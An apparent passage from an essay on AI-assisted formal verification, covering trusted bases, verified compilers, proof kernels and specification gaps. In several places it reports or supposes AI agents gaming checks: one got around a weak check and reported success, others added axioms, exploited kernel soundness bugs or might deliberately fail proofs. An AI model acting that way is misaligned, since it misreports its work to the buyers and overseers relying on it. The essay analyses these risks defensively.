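- It uses the version of the library that Claude proved, including any patches.
- It is the same compiled RISC-V program, with a single thread (it does one thing at a time) and static linking (all the library code it needs is built into it).
- The picture is smaller than 64 MB, and the program has the memory budget that the proof assumes.
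- The processor and Linux behave as the model describes.

Almost no real app meets all these conditions. Most phones and laptops don't have RISC-V processors, and most apps call a library in ways that its fuzz tests don't. For an ordinary developer, the result is very good evidence about the library's source code, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the app. Most memory errors in the source would probably show up on RISC-V too, so a proof for RISC-V makes them much less likely on other processors. The proof doesn't rule out errors in functions that the fuzz test never calls.

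Even the developer who meets every condition learns only that the program exits normally, and the picture could still come out upside down. A saboteur could write a library that decodes every picture correctly except those carrying a secret mark, in which it replaces one face with another, and the no-crash proof would still go through. A buyer who doesn't trust the producer can pay on delivery for protection against crashes and memory errors, but should pay only what that protection is worth.

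This is still valuable, because attackers often break into systems through memory errors. One model of the machine served all 239 proofs, because "doesn't crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML parser. Each library's share of S, the specification term in the formula from the first section, is therefore tiny. The weak point is q, the chance that accepted work still fails the buyer.

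### When the output has to be right

A program is functionally correct if it gives the right output for every input. Its specification has to define the right output, so an image decoder's specification has to define the right picture for every valid file. Metz stresses that somebody has to write such rules before an AI system can prove that an application follows them.

An experiment on logic bugs suggests how much the missing rules matter. Logic bugs are errors in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model Claude Mythos 5 old source code containing 21 such bugs, nine of them in the database SQLite. A bug counted as found only if the model produced an input on which the faulty and corrected versions gave different results. When the model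 had to work out the rules from the code, it found 11 bugs by code review and eight by writing informal proofs of correctness. When the researchers told it the rule, it found 20 by review and 21 by proof. Fuzzing with the model's help found none without the rules and only one with them.

Finding the violation was almost routine for Mythos 5 once it knew what the code was supposed to do. The model may have remembered some of these bugs from its training data, since Claude models from Opus 5 onwards could recall most of those disclosed up to 2024. But memory would have helped in both conditions, so it can't easily explain the gap.

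Proving seems to be going the same way, at least for small programs. "Vericoding" means generating code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. When researchers published a benchmark for it in 2025, off-the-shelf models solved 27% of the Lean tasks. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, ran newer models on 423 of these tasks. Models from the leading American companies did about as well as before when Yao kept the original method and turned off extended reasoning. But GPT-5.4 solved 95% when it could search Mathlib and work as an agent, with up to 50 model calls per task. Yao calls for harder benchmarks drawn from modern code. The tasks also come with their specifications, so the 95% doesn't measure the share of ordinary programming jobs that AI could now deliver with a useful proof.

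*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) studies real software and reports similarly favorable results for the agent. The agent used Verus, which adds specifications to the programming language Rust, and took 11.4 hours to prove that a cryptographic library meets its contracts, the specifications of its individual functions. The developers had reported five months of effort. This result appears to be the source of a more dramatic claim that AI verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, when three experts had needed five months.

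The paper warns against comparing the two times. The five months are calendar time, and nobody measured the working hours. The 11.4 hours began only after people had written the contracts, supplied a library of trusted facts, divided the job into targets and chosen the order in which to prove them. That time measures P, the effort of proving, and leaves out nearly all of S. The theorem also establishes only that the functions compute what their contracts require, not that Signal is secure. Attackers might still break the encryption itself, or learn a secret key by timing the calculations.

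*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives a more useful ratio, because its agents both wrote the programs and proved them correct. They built a collection of security software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof, and the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold saving is possible only if the work that didn't get cheaper made up at most 5% of the old cost. Writing contracts used to be a large part of the work, so the agents must have made that cheaper too.

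The cheaper verification was sometimes unreliable. An encoder for post-quantum cryptography passed its proof although it was correct for only one set of parameters. A key derivation, the step that computes a secret key from other data, passed every check with its parts in the wrong order. An agent got around a weak check and reported success.

The most natural comparison with seL4 is another kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. They spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus rent for several cloud machines. The agents read 174.3 billion tokens, nearly all at the discounted rate for recently read text, and wrote 235 million. At the metered prices that applied to Gloeckle's textbook, these tokens would have cost about $104,000,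 35 times as much as the subscriptions.

Even $104,000 would pay for only about half a person-year at the salary assumed above, whereas seL4 took 20 person-years. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two proofs don't establish the same things and the xv6 researchers could draw on nearly two decades of better tools. The price of the computing also leaves out the time of the two researchers, who knew what to ask for. The agents received 6,058 prompts, apparently from them, over 2,153 hours of activity, or about one every 21 minutes.

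### Using an old program as the specification

For some jobs, the existing program supplies the specification. If a company wants its old payroll system in a new programming language, the new system should do whatever the old one does, so nobody has to write down the payroll rules again. The same is true of making a program faster or tidying up its code. A person defines once what it means for two programs to be equivalent, and a tool can then produce the specification for each new job from the old code.

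Theorem tried this on *Logical Foundations*, a textbook whose definitions and theorems are written in Rocq. AI models had to translate all 1,276 of its statements into Lean and prove each translation equivalent to the original. Rocq checked the proofs, so the system first converted each Lean translation back into Rocq.

Equivalence needs some care, because Rocq and Lean each define even the whole numbers for themselves. Theorem's tool asks for a conversion *to* that turns each Rocq number into a Lean number and another, *from*, that undoes it. A Lean version of addition, ⊕, is then a correct translation if

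*to*(*a* + *b*) = *to*(*a*) ⊕ *to*(*b*)

for all numbers *a* and *b*. Theorems are trickier. If the tool only asked whether the original and the translation were both provable, a model could translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and pass. The tool therefore also requires the two statements to match part by part.

The models proved 1,237 of the statements (97%) without human help. Six very hard statements among the remaining 39 blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then did the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years for the whole job, including 2.5 years for the proofs, and so claims a speed-up of about 350 times on verification.

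This figure deserves some scepticism because nobody has done the job by hand, so the 2.5 years are a guess. The 15 hours leave out the work of building the tool, and the comparison ignores the cost of running the models. A textbook is also much tidier than a payroll system, as Theorem acknowledges, and the models depended heavily on this tidiness. More than 90% of the statements build on earlier ones, and no model succeeded when it attempted more than nine of these dependencies at once. The models did well when they could treat each finished piece as settled and work on the next, but old business software often isn't divided so cleanly.

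lf-lean's use of one specification for many translations should have lasting value. Once a buyer has accepted the definition of equivalence, they don't have to read a new specification for each translation, even if there are a thousand. In the earlier table's example, only ten deliveries shared a specification. But an equivalent program has the same bugs as the original, and someone who doesn't know what the old system does won't know what the new one does either.

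Python's manual doesn't specify what should happen in many unusual cases, so in practice the behavior of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove properties of the translation. By November 2026 the agents had finished 4,071 functions, or 16% of the code, counting only functions that a second agent had accepted. They had also produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

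The proofs are about the Lean copies, though, and only testing checks that those copies match the C code that people run. That wouldn't be enough for a buyer who fears sabotage, because a producer could make the copy differ from the original on an input that the tests are unlikely to include. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving a property of the compiled program directly, which was feasible because the property was so simple.

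### Keeping a proof alive

A theorem stays proved, but a proof about software can break whenever someone adds a feature or updates the tools. Langley reports that the seL4 team had to practise "proof engineering", which means arranging proofs so that a code change breaks as little of them as possible.

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes the repair of a proof that had stopped working even though the code hadn't changed. Quentin Ochem works for AdaCore, which makes the SPARK tools. Seven years earlier, he had proved the correctness of some code for moving data safely around memory. The newest prover could no longer complete the proof because it used different rules of thumb in its search. Ochem knew how to fix this by running the prover, looking at what failed, allowing more time and adding hints, but it would have taken several days, and he put it off for years.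 An AI agent did it in about an hour, with a few suggestions from him. He then had the agent simplify the proof, which reduced the time limit the prover needed for each check from 600 seconds to 120. Most of the hour was spent running the prover, which costs much less than running a language model.

This is one small program, already full of notes on why it was correct, and its owner sells the technology. Still, repairs may matter more to the lifetime cost than the first proof does. If the first proof costs P and each new release costs a fraction *r* of that to repair, then *n* releases bring the total to

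P(1 + *rn*).

With *r* at 10%, a program released monthly costs 7P over five years. If the first proof became free but repairs cost as much as before, that total would fall by only a seventh. If AI reduces the cost of repairs at the same rate as the cost of the first proof, the total falls at that rate too.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* leaves open whether people can maintain the agent's proofs as the library changes. Proofs about compiled code look especially fragile, because a new version of the compiler can rearrange the instructions even when the source hasn't changed. Instead of maintaining the proofs, the owner could discard them and have an agent prove the new version from scratch, since nobody reads the 750,000 lines of proof behind a typical entry point. That makes sense if proving is cheap enough, and Langley suspects that proof engineering may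 matter much less with enough automation.

For a buyer who pays on delivery, each release is a new contribution and needs its own proof, but the specification can usually be reused. If a new release only makes the program faster, the buyer can run the checker against the old specification and pay if the proof passes. If the release adds a feature, someone has to specify that feature.

### When no proof arrives

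A finished proof establishes the property it covers. If the search for a proof fails, the program may have a bug, the specification may require something that was never true, or the prover may not have been good enough. Langley describes the galling experience of working on a proof for many hours before realising that the goal is false. Ochem also says that engineers sometimes find out late that the code they are trying to prove correct is wrong.

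How much a failure reveals depends on how good the prover is. Let *b* be the share of programs that really violate their specification and *c* the chance that the prover succeeds when the program is correct. It never succeeds on an incorrect one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a program is at fault after a failed search is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)).

The table works this out for an invented case in which one program in ten is faulty.

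| Chance of proving a correct program | Chance of a fault after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 99% | 92% |

A failed proof is a good reason to stop a release if the prover is excellent, but most of a mediocre prover's failures are false alarms, which engineers would soon learn to ignore. So as provers improve, both their proofs and their failures become more useful to buyers. This holds only if the prover is really trying to find a proof. An AI system could discredit a competitor's correct program by deliberately failing to prove it.

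A safer way to settle the question is to ask for an input that makes the program break its specification, because the buyer can run the program on that input and see the result. A seller can then earn money by delivering either a proof or a counterexample, and the buyer doesn't have to trust the seller in either case. In the Anthropic and Theorem project, Claude's failed attempts at proof led it to bugs, and its patches then made proofs possible. If nobody delivers a proof or a counterexample for a program, the buyer can refuse to pay but has no cheap way to find out whether the program is safe to use.

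## What must a buyer still trust once a proof has been checked?

When the kernel accepts a proof, the buyer knows that a theorem follows from certain axioms, but not that a program will work on a real computer. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean, and for software it is much larger than the kernel.

### From the proof down to the processor

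Suppose a seller delivers a sorting program in C, with a checked proof that it sorts every list. The buyer must still trust that the kernel checked the proof correctly and that the axioms don't contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's three standard axioms are probably consistent, since mathematicians have worked with similar assumptions for decades. The buyer mainly has to make sure that the seller hasn't added others, as the agents in Meta's textbook project sometimes did.

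The proof also depends on a mathematical definition of what each C statement does. The official C standard is in prose, so somebody has to write that definition, and it may not match what compilers do. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe a mismatch of this kind inside GCC, one of the main C compilers. The middle part of GCC assumes that the origin of a pointer (a stored memory address) matters, while the last part treats pointers as plain numbers. These assumptions permit different optimizations and can't both be right.

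Programs that do several things at once are even harder to define. In a post for Antithesis (2026), a testing company he has joined, Wayne describes a C++ program with two threads. Each thread checks whether a counter is zero and, if so, adds one. The counter should end at 1, but if both threads check before either adds, it ends at 2. Wayne saw no failures in his first 100,000 runs and eight in another six million. With optimization on, the compiler replaces "add one" with "set to one", which hides the mistake. A proof about this tiny program would have to account for C++'s rules for threads, the compiler, its settings and the number of processor cores.

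Even when the language is clearly defined, a buyer must trust the compiler to follow that definition, and the assembler and linker to turn the compiler's output into a finished program correctly. In December 2026 Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's researchers had used AI to find previously undisclosed bugs in the Rust compiler. They also found a flaw in Caliptra, a component that helps a chip run only approved firmware (its built-in software). The flaw could have let unapproved firmware run. A sorting program that has been proved correct can still give wrong answers if the firmware or operating system beneath it interferes, or if the processor doesn't behave as its manual describes.

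The chance that something in the trusted base is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each part is wrong. A buyer therefore gains most by removing the riskiest parts. The compiler is a good candidate because the most popular compilers have millions of lines of code.

### Verified compilers

A verified compiler comes with a proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it translates. This means that if the source program never does anything the language leaves undefined, the compiled program behaves only in ways the source allows. The source may allow more than one behaviour. In C, for example, when a program adds the results of two functions, the compiler can choose which function is called first.

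This theorem fits together with the seller's proof. Let *G* be the set of behaviours that the specification permits, B(*S*) the behaviours that the definition of C allows for the source program *S*, and B(*M*) the behaviours of the machine code *M*. Then:

- The seller's proof establishes B(*S*) ⊆ *G*, so everything the source allows is permitted.
- The compiler's theorem establishes B(*M*) ⊆ B(*S*), so the machine code does only what the source allows.
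- Together they give B(*M*) ⊆ *G*, so the machine code does only what the specification permits.

The last line no longer includes the definition of C. A mistake in that definition would either make one of the two proofs fail or not affect the conclusion. A verified compiler can therefore remove both the compiler and the language definition from the trusted base. In a comment under *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala argues more generally that verifying a system from end to end catches mistakes in the specifications of its internal parts.

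The compiler's theorem guarantees nothing if the sorting program writes outside its array, because C leaves the result undefined. The seller's proof has to show that it never does. The theorem also covers what a program outputs but not how long it takes, so a compiler that satisfies it could still produce code that leaks a secret key through its timing.

CompCert is the best-known verified compiler. It translates nearly all of C into machine instructions through a series of intermediate languages, and its developers proved in Rocq that each step preserves the program's meaning. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), this took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Researchers later tested C compilers on huge numbers of random programs and found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in Clang. They found only a few in CompCert, none of them in the translation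 steps with proofs.

A user of CompCert still has to trust the tools that turn the Rocq code into a running compiler, as well as the assembler and linker. Users of CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, have less to trust. Its developers had the compiler compile itself inside the logic of the proof assistant HOL4, so the theorem covers the compiler's own machine code. Users still have to trust HOL4's kernel, the model of the processor and a little unverified code for input and output.

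Most programmers use neither, because GCC and Clang support more languages and produce faster code. Some people predict that AI will make it possible to prove GCC and Clang correct. Proofs about compilers already seem to be getting faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, with only guidance from the post's author, wrote a 7,800-line proof that one step in CertiRocq, another verified compiler, is correct. It took about 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand.

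### Doing without a verified compiler

A buyer can also use an ordinary compiler and check each compilation separately. A program called a validator compares the code before and after translation and tries to prove that the new version does only what the old one allowed. The compiler can then have bugs, or even be malicious, as long as the validator catches any wrong translations.

Alive2 does this for optimizations in LLVM, the toolkit behind Clang and the Rust compiler. It turns the comparison into a logical formula and passes it to the SMT solver Z3. The buyer has to trust Alive2, Z3 and the definition of LLVM's intermediate language instead of the optimizer. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* describes a search for wrong optimizations that Alive2 approves, using random programs and every program in a set of small ones. The search found very little, though according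 to the post, bugs probably remain in features these tests hardly touched. Validation also has to be repeated for every compilation, and the solver may fail to reach an answer on large pieces of code.

Another option is to prove properties of the machine code directly, as Anthropic and Theorem did for RISC-V programs. This removes both the source language and the compiler from the trusted base. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) points out that AlphaProof Code, a similar project at Google DeepMind, is limited to single-threaded code, as the RISC-V work is.

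### What a reusable proof costs

The proof of a compiler is expensive, but thousands of projects can share it. If the proof costs *F* and each project spends *i* on connecting its own work to it, then with *n* projects the cost for each is

*F*/*n* + *i*.

At $200,000 per person-year, CompCert's three person-years come to $600,000. The table shows the cost per project, excluding maintenance, for two invented values of *i*.

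| Projects sharing the proof | Cost per project if connecting costs $100 | Cost per project if connecting costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600,100 | $605,000 |
| 100 | $6,100 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | $160 | $5,060 |

With 10,000 projects, a tenfold fall in the cost of the proof would save each project only $54, while cutting the cost of connecting from $5,000 to $100 would save each one $4,900. The same holds for verified kernels, cryptographic libraries and parsers. Once many people use a component, how easily other proofs can build on it matters much more than what its own proof cost.

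A flaw in the trusted base of a popular component affects everyone who uses it, which makes the flaw more valuable to a saboteur. But the component's users can split the cost of a close examination that few of them could afford alone.

### Why verified parts often don't fit together

In practice, connecting proofs can take a great deal of work. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* (2026) says that researchers have produced dozens of incompatible definitions of C, of computer memory and of programs that run in parallel. Within one family of tools, proofs combine well. For example, VST, a system for proving C programs correct, uses CompCert's definition of C, so a proof in VST also holds for the compiled program. Outside such families, verified systems are mostly isolated from one another.

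The three-line chain above works only if B(*S*) means the same thing in the seller's proof and in the compiler's theorem. If the seller used a different definition of C, someone has to prove that the seller's definition allows everything the compiler's definition allows for this program. That claim may be hard to prove, or false, for instance because one definition treats pointers as plain numbers and the other doesn't. Without that proof, the buyer can't combine the seller's proof and the compiler's theorem into a guarantee, even if both are correct.

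Galois wants every major language to have one shared definition that extends down to the hardware. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod agree that the pieces have to be designed to fit, and say that people discover how to phrase a definition only when they try to use it with other definitions. They say little of this has happened because no single company controls the definition of C or would gain enough from improving it, and because universities reward new research more than decades of maintenance. They estimate that a big step forward would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is tiny compared with spending on AI.

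AI could do much of the tedious work of relating one definition to another. But it can't prove which definition of C is right, because that depends on what existing compilers do and what programmers rely on.

### Two libraries in use

Microsoft's engineers are rewriting SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, in Rust. The tool Aeneas translates ordinary Rust code into functions in Lean, where people and AI systems can prove that the functions compute the right results. Lean's developers stress that the engineers don't have to write in a special style for this. They can keep optimizing the code for particular processors and adapt the proofs. Son Ho, who works on the project at Microsoft, reports that the team now verifies code faster than it can write it.

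Anyone who relies on these proofs still trusts that Aeneas translates Rust faithfully, since the proofs are about its Lean output. They also trust the Rust compiler, the processor, and any code that Aeneas doesn't translate, such as hand-written machine instructions.

SampCert protects personal data in a commercial Amazon cloud service. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that the published numbers reveal very little about any one person. The noise must follow an exact probability distribution, and Ilya Mironov showed that some earlier programs leaked private data because computers round decimal numbers. SampCert draws its noise from distributions over whole numbers, and more than 12,000 lines of Lean prove that it does so correctly, partly using Mathlib's results on Fourier analysis. It is more than twice as fast as a popular unverified library at producing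 one common kind of noise.

SampCert uses a custom tool to extract the running program from the Lean code, so users have to trust that tool but not Lean's compiler. They must also trust whatever runs the extracted code, and the source of its random bits. An attacker who can predict those bits can subtract the noise, even if the proof is correct.

### Checking the checker

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in it. Nobody can read all 17 million lines, so trust in the proof depends on the checking.

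Earlier that year, Lean's kernel had accepted a false proof. In July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a mistake in the kernel's code, and that Lean's underlying logic was sound. The developers had a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. But the false proof had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had read about the second bug.

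Such mistakes, called soundness bugs, also occur in tools other than Lean. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* used a leading AI model to search five popular verification tools and found confirmed soundness bugs in Z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but none in ACL2. Rocq and Verus checked some of the software proofs described earlier, and Verus relies on an SMT solver that is far larger than a kernel like Lean's.

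Those particular proofs may still be correct. But a dishonest producer can search for a bug that an honest one would rarely hit by accident, just as it can search for a gap in a specification. One bug may let the producer "prove" any statement, so it could use that bug to win every contract until somebody fixes it.

The simplest protection is to require several separately written kernels to accept the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a dishonest producer has a 5% chance of finding a usable bug in any given kernel. If the buyer requires two kernels whose bugs are unrelated, the chance of finding a bug in both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance of cheating the buyer should be lower still, because a single proof has to get past both kernels. The July incident shows why the kernels need to be independent and up to date. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because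 its developers had copied that part of the design.

Properties of checkers can also be proved. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced four additional kernels in October. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it can never accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so users don't have to trust Claude for this, but they still have to accept that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this power can prove its own consistency, so some such assumption will always remain.

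Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program, could still have bugs. The developers therefore wrote a second version in Rust, con-ron, and used Aeneas to prove that it follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well. Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, addresses this problem by running on CakeML, so its soundness proof covers the machine code.

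These extra checks take little time or effort. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, and a single command now runs a proof through the official kernel and all four additional ones. A buyer can also keep old proofs and check them again whenever somebody fixes a kernel, although the buyer may already have paid the seller by then.

Even a perfect kernel doesn't check whether the seller proved what the buyer ordered, so buyers also need Comparator. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator's guarantee holds only if the seller's files can't escape the sandbox they run in, the buyer doesn't run Comparator with administrator rights, and the kernel is correct. If the buyer also turns on nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

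Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a similar tool that already checks submissions for a marketplace of theorem bounties. SafeVerify compares the compiled versions of the buyer's and seller's files, but the buyer has to compile them in a sandbox. In *Updates*, SafeVerify's developer recommends running both tools. The developer has also set up a registry of AI-written proofs where human experts can sign off on the statements.

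Many people skip these steps. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone can rely on it, and that nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's papers. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error, so formal proofs would be useful. But a buyer who hears only that a proof "was checked in Lean" should ask which statement was proved, which axioms the proof uses and which kernels checked it.

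### Flaws that testing finds after a proof

Will Wilson, the head of Antithesis, doubts that proof can do as much as its supporters hope. According to Inc. Russia, he objects that a mathematical proof can't protect against hardware faults or users' mistakes. He adds that Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more flaws in the code. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Wilson also told Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026) that proof is the right tool for some problems.

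Raft, a method that lets a group of servers keep identical records even when some fail, illustrates Wilson's point. Researchers proved long ago that Raft is correct under certain assumptions, but Antithesis found bugs in every major implementation it tested. Programmers had changed the method to make it faster, added features the proof didn't cover, or broken one of the proof's assumptions.

In November 2026 Antithesis tried to close this gap for two widely used Raft libraries. Claude Fable 5.2 read the code and wrote a mathematical model of each library's design. The researchers reviewed the safety properties and decided which features to include. They then alternated between searching the model for errors, testing the real code and attempting proofs. When the code did something the model didn't allow, they fixed whichever was wrong. They proved that both designs are safe once the bugs are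 fixed. Only testing connects those designs to the code, though the final models matched the code in every test.

The best reply to Wilson is that a proof narrows where failures can lie. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* concedes that every proof rests on many assumptions, including that the operating system and hardware work. It defends verification as a way to raise assurance step by step, even if perfection is out of reach. CompCert's record supports the claim that proofs narrow where failures lie, since the random tests found bugs only outside the proved steps. Researchers who studied failures in verified distributed systems traced them to wrong assumptions about the unverified parts. When testers find a flaw in verified software, the proof still holds, and they learn which assumption to fix.

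Proof is also better than testing at catching rare errors. Wayne's two-threaded program failed about once in 750,000 runs, and at that rate 100,000 test runs would miss the bug about 88% of the time. Testing is better at revealing false assumptions, because it uses the real compiler, operating system and processor.

Wilson's objection covers both random hardware faults and false assumptions about the compiler or operating system. The false assumptions are more dangerous to a buyer who fears sabotage, because a dishonest seller can also read the list of assumptions and design the program to exploit the weakest one. A random hardware fault is as likely to hit honest work as dishonest work, and the usual remedies, such as backups and error-correcting memory, work for both.

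It matters who supplies each part of the trusted base. If the seller delivers a compiled program with a proof about its source code, the seller could have changed the program so that it no longer matches that source. A careful buyer compiles the source code with a compiler they chose and checks the proof with their own up-to-date kernels. To cheat, the seller would then need an unfixed bug in one of these tools. AI models have already found such bugs in Rocq, Verus and the Rust compiler.

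## Can AI write the specifications, and who checks them?

Once a buyer checks proofs with up-to-date kernels and chooses their own compiler, a dishonest seller's best remaining target is the specification. Kleppmann expects that as AI automates proofs, the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones anybody cared about. The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what the buyer wanted. No kernel can detect it, because a proof contains no record of what the buyer wanted.

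Most of the cost also moves to the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude cost a median of $0.25 to write a specification or a small program and $1.17 to attempt a proof. One specification, one program and one proof attempt therefore cost about $1.70. At the $200,000 per person-year assumed earlier, an expert costs about $110 an hour. If the expert reads the specification for five minutes, that costs about $9, over five times as much as all of the AI's work.

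### An empty list is in order

If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

People make this mistake in practice. *The Specification Spectrum*, an article on the website of Imperial College London's computing department, replaces two example tests of a sorting program with a more general one, which runs the program on thousands of random lists and checks that each result is in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass the new test but fail the old ones, one of which required 1, 3, 2 to become 1, 2, 3.

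The obvious repair is to add that the output contains the same items, but that phrase needs care too. If it means that every number in the output must occur in the input, the empty list still passes. If every number in the input must also occur in the output, a program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose a duplicate. The rule that works compares counts:

For every number *x*, *x* occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

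Together with "in order", this allows only one correct output for each list of whole numbers. The smallest number must come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

The same two rules can allow more than one order when the items are records. Suppose a city sorts bids for a contract by price. Equal bids can appear in either order, so a software seller could write a program that always lists a favoured company first in a tie, and its proof would still pass.

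### What must not happen

Both rules describe only the list that comes out. A program could return the right list and also send a copy to a stranger.

Many specifications fail to rule out unwanted behavior. In *Rewrite all the code all the time*, Chlipala quotes a requirement for a vending machine: while product X is in stock, when a customer presses the button for X and inserts its price, the machine shall dispense one X. A machine that also gave away its whole stock at midnight would meet this requirement.

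Adding prohibitions one by one doesn't help much, because a saboteur needs only one harm that the buyer forgot to prohibit. Metz notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application. Listing what the program may do and forbidding the rest is safer. The sorting program may be allowed only to read its input, use a fixed amount of memory and return a list within a certain number of steps. A proof that it follows this rule excludes leaks over the network even if the buyer never thought of them. Chlipala argues in *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* that proofs can rule out many kinds of subversion this way, without anyone anticipating the particular method.

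This works only for actions that the model of the machine includes, so a model that leaves out time can't rule out timing leaks. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* cites such leaks as a reason to treat verification as one of several layers of defence.

Sometimes the missing rule is hard to state at all. de Moura reports that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompression always recovers the original data, at every compression level, for data smaller than 1 GB. That is an excellent guarantee against losing data, but the theorem has no rule about size. A compressor and decompressor that merely copied the data would satisfy it too. (The AI's version had also passed zlib's test suite, which is separate evidence.)

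A buyer can't fix this by requiring every output to be smaller than its input. There are 2^*n* files of *n* bits and only 2^*n* − 1 shorter ones, so a program that shrank them all would compress two of them to the same file and couldn't recover both. The buyer needs a messier requirement, perhaps that no file may grow by more than a few bytes and that certain sample files must shrink by half.

### Ways to test a specification

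*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that AI should help people state what they want in a form that a computer can check, from a few example tests to a complete specification in a specialised language. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to remove the duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could be 1, 3, 4 if the user wanted to drop every number that appears more than once. He regards checking the specifications as the central bottleneck, because only the user knows what the user meant.

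The check that takes the least work uses examples with known correct outputs, and it can be done before anyone writes the program. Lahiri calls a specification sound on a set of examples if it allows all the correct outputs, and measures its completeness by altering those outputs and counting how many altered outputs the specification rejects. The table shows this check for one sorting example with four altered outputs.

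| Output for the input 3, 1, 2 | "In order" | "In order, with the same counts" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (correct) | Passes | Passes |
| 1, 3, 2 | Fails | Fails |
| 1, 2 | Passes | Fails |
| 1, 2, 4 | Passes | Fails |
| Empty list | Passes | Fails |

Both specifications are sound on this example, but the first excludes only one of the four wrong outputs. The method can also catch errors that experts miss. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required only that every element of the result be in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty list would always satisfy it. Lahiri's automated check found the fault, an "if" that should have been "if and only if".

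Examples can also help settle what the user wants, because answering yes or no about a concrete case is much easier than reading logical formulas. Lahiri's group built TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a given output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

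But examples test only the cases somebody chose. A specification that exempted every list beginning with 8,051 would get a perfect score unless one of the examples began with that number. Lahiri wants the altered outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make, and a planted exception needn't resemble any of them.

Another check is to attempt a proof for a program the buyer knows is broken. If the proof succeeds, the specification doesn't cover the fault. Google DeepMind used this check when it verified parts of the Signal protocol with AlphaProof Code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the system could not verify older versions with known flaws. This is good evidence that the specification covers those flaws, but it can't show anything about undiscovered ones.

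For standard algorithms, the buyer can compare the program's answers with published ones. The agent in *The Prover Is the Judge* produced some faulty code that passed its proofs. The agent's developers resolved those faults by checking the code against known answers, testing it against other software and having people review the specifications.

Buyers who can't read Lean can have a model translate the specification back into plain language, then compare the translation with their original request. The model should be given only the formal version, because otherwise it may repeat the request and hide where the specification differs. This works well for catching a missing clause or an extra assumption, but it can't reveal a requirement that the buyer never expressed, since that would be missing from both texts.

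The buyer can also commission a second specification from someone who hasn't seen the first, and ask for a proof that the two are equivalent. If the proof fails, at least one specification may be wrong, or the request may have been ambiguous. If it succeeds, both writers may still have made the same mistake.

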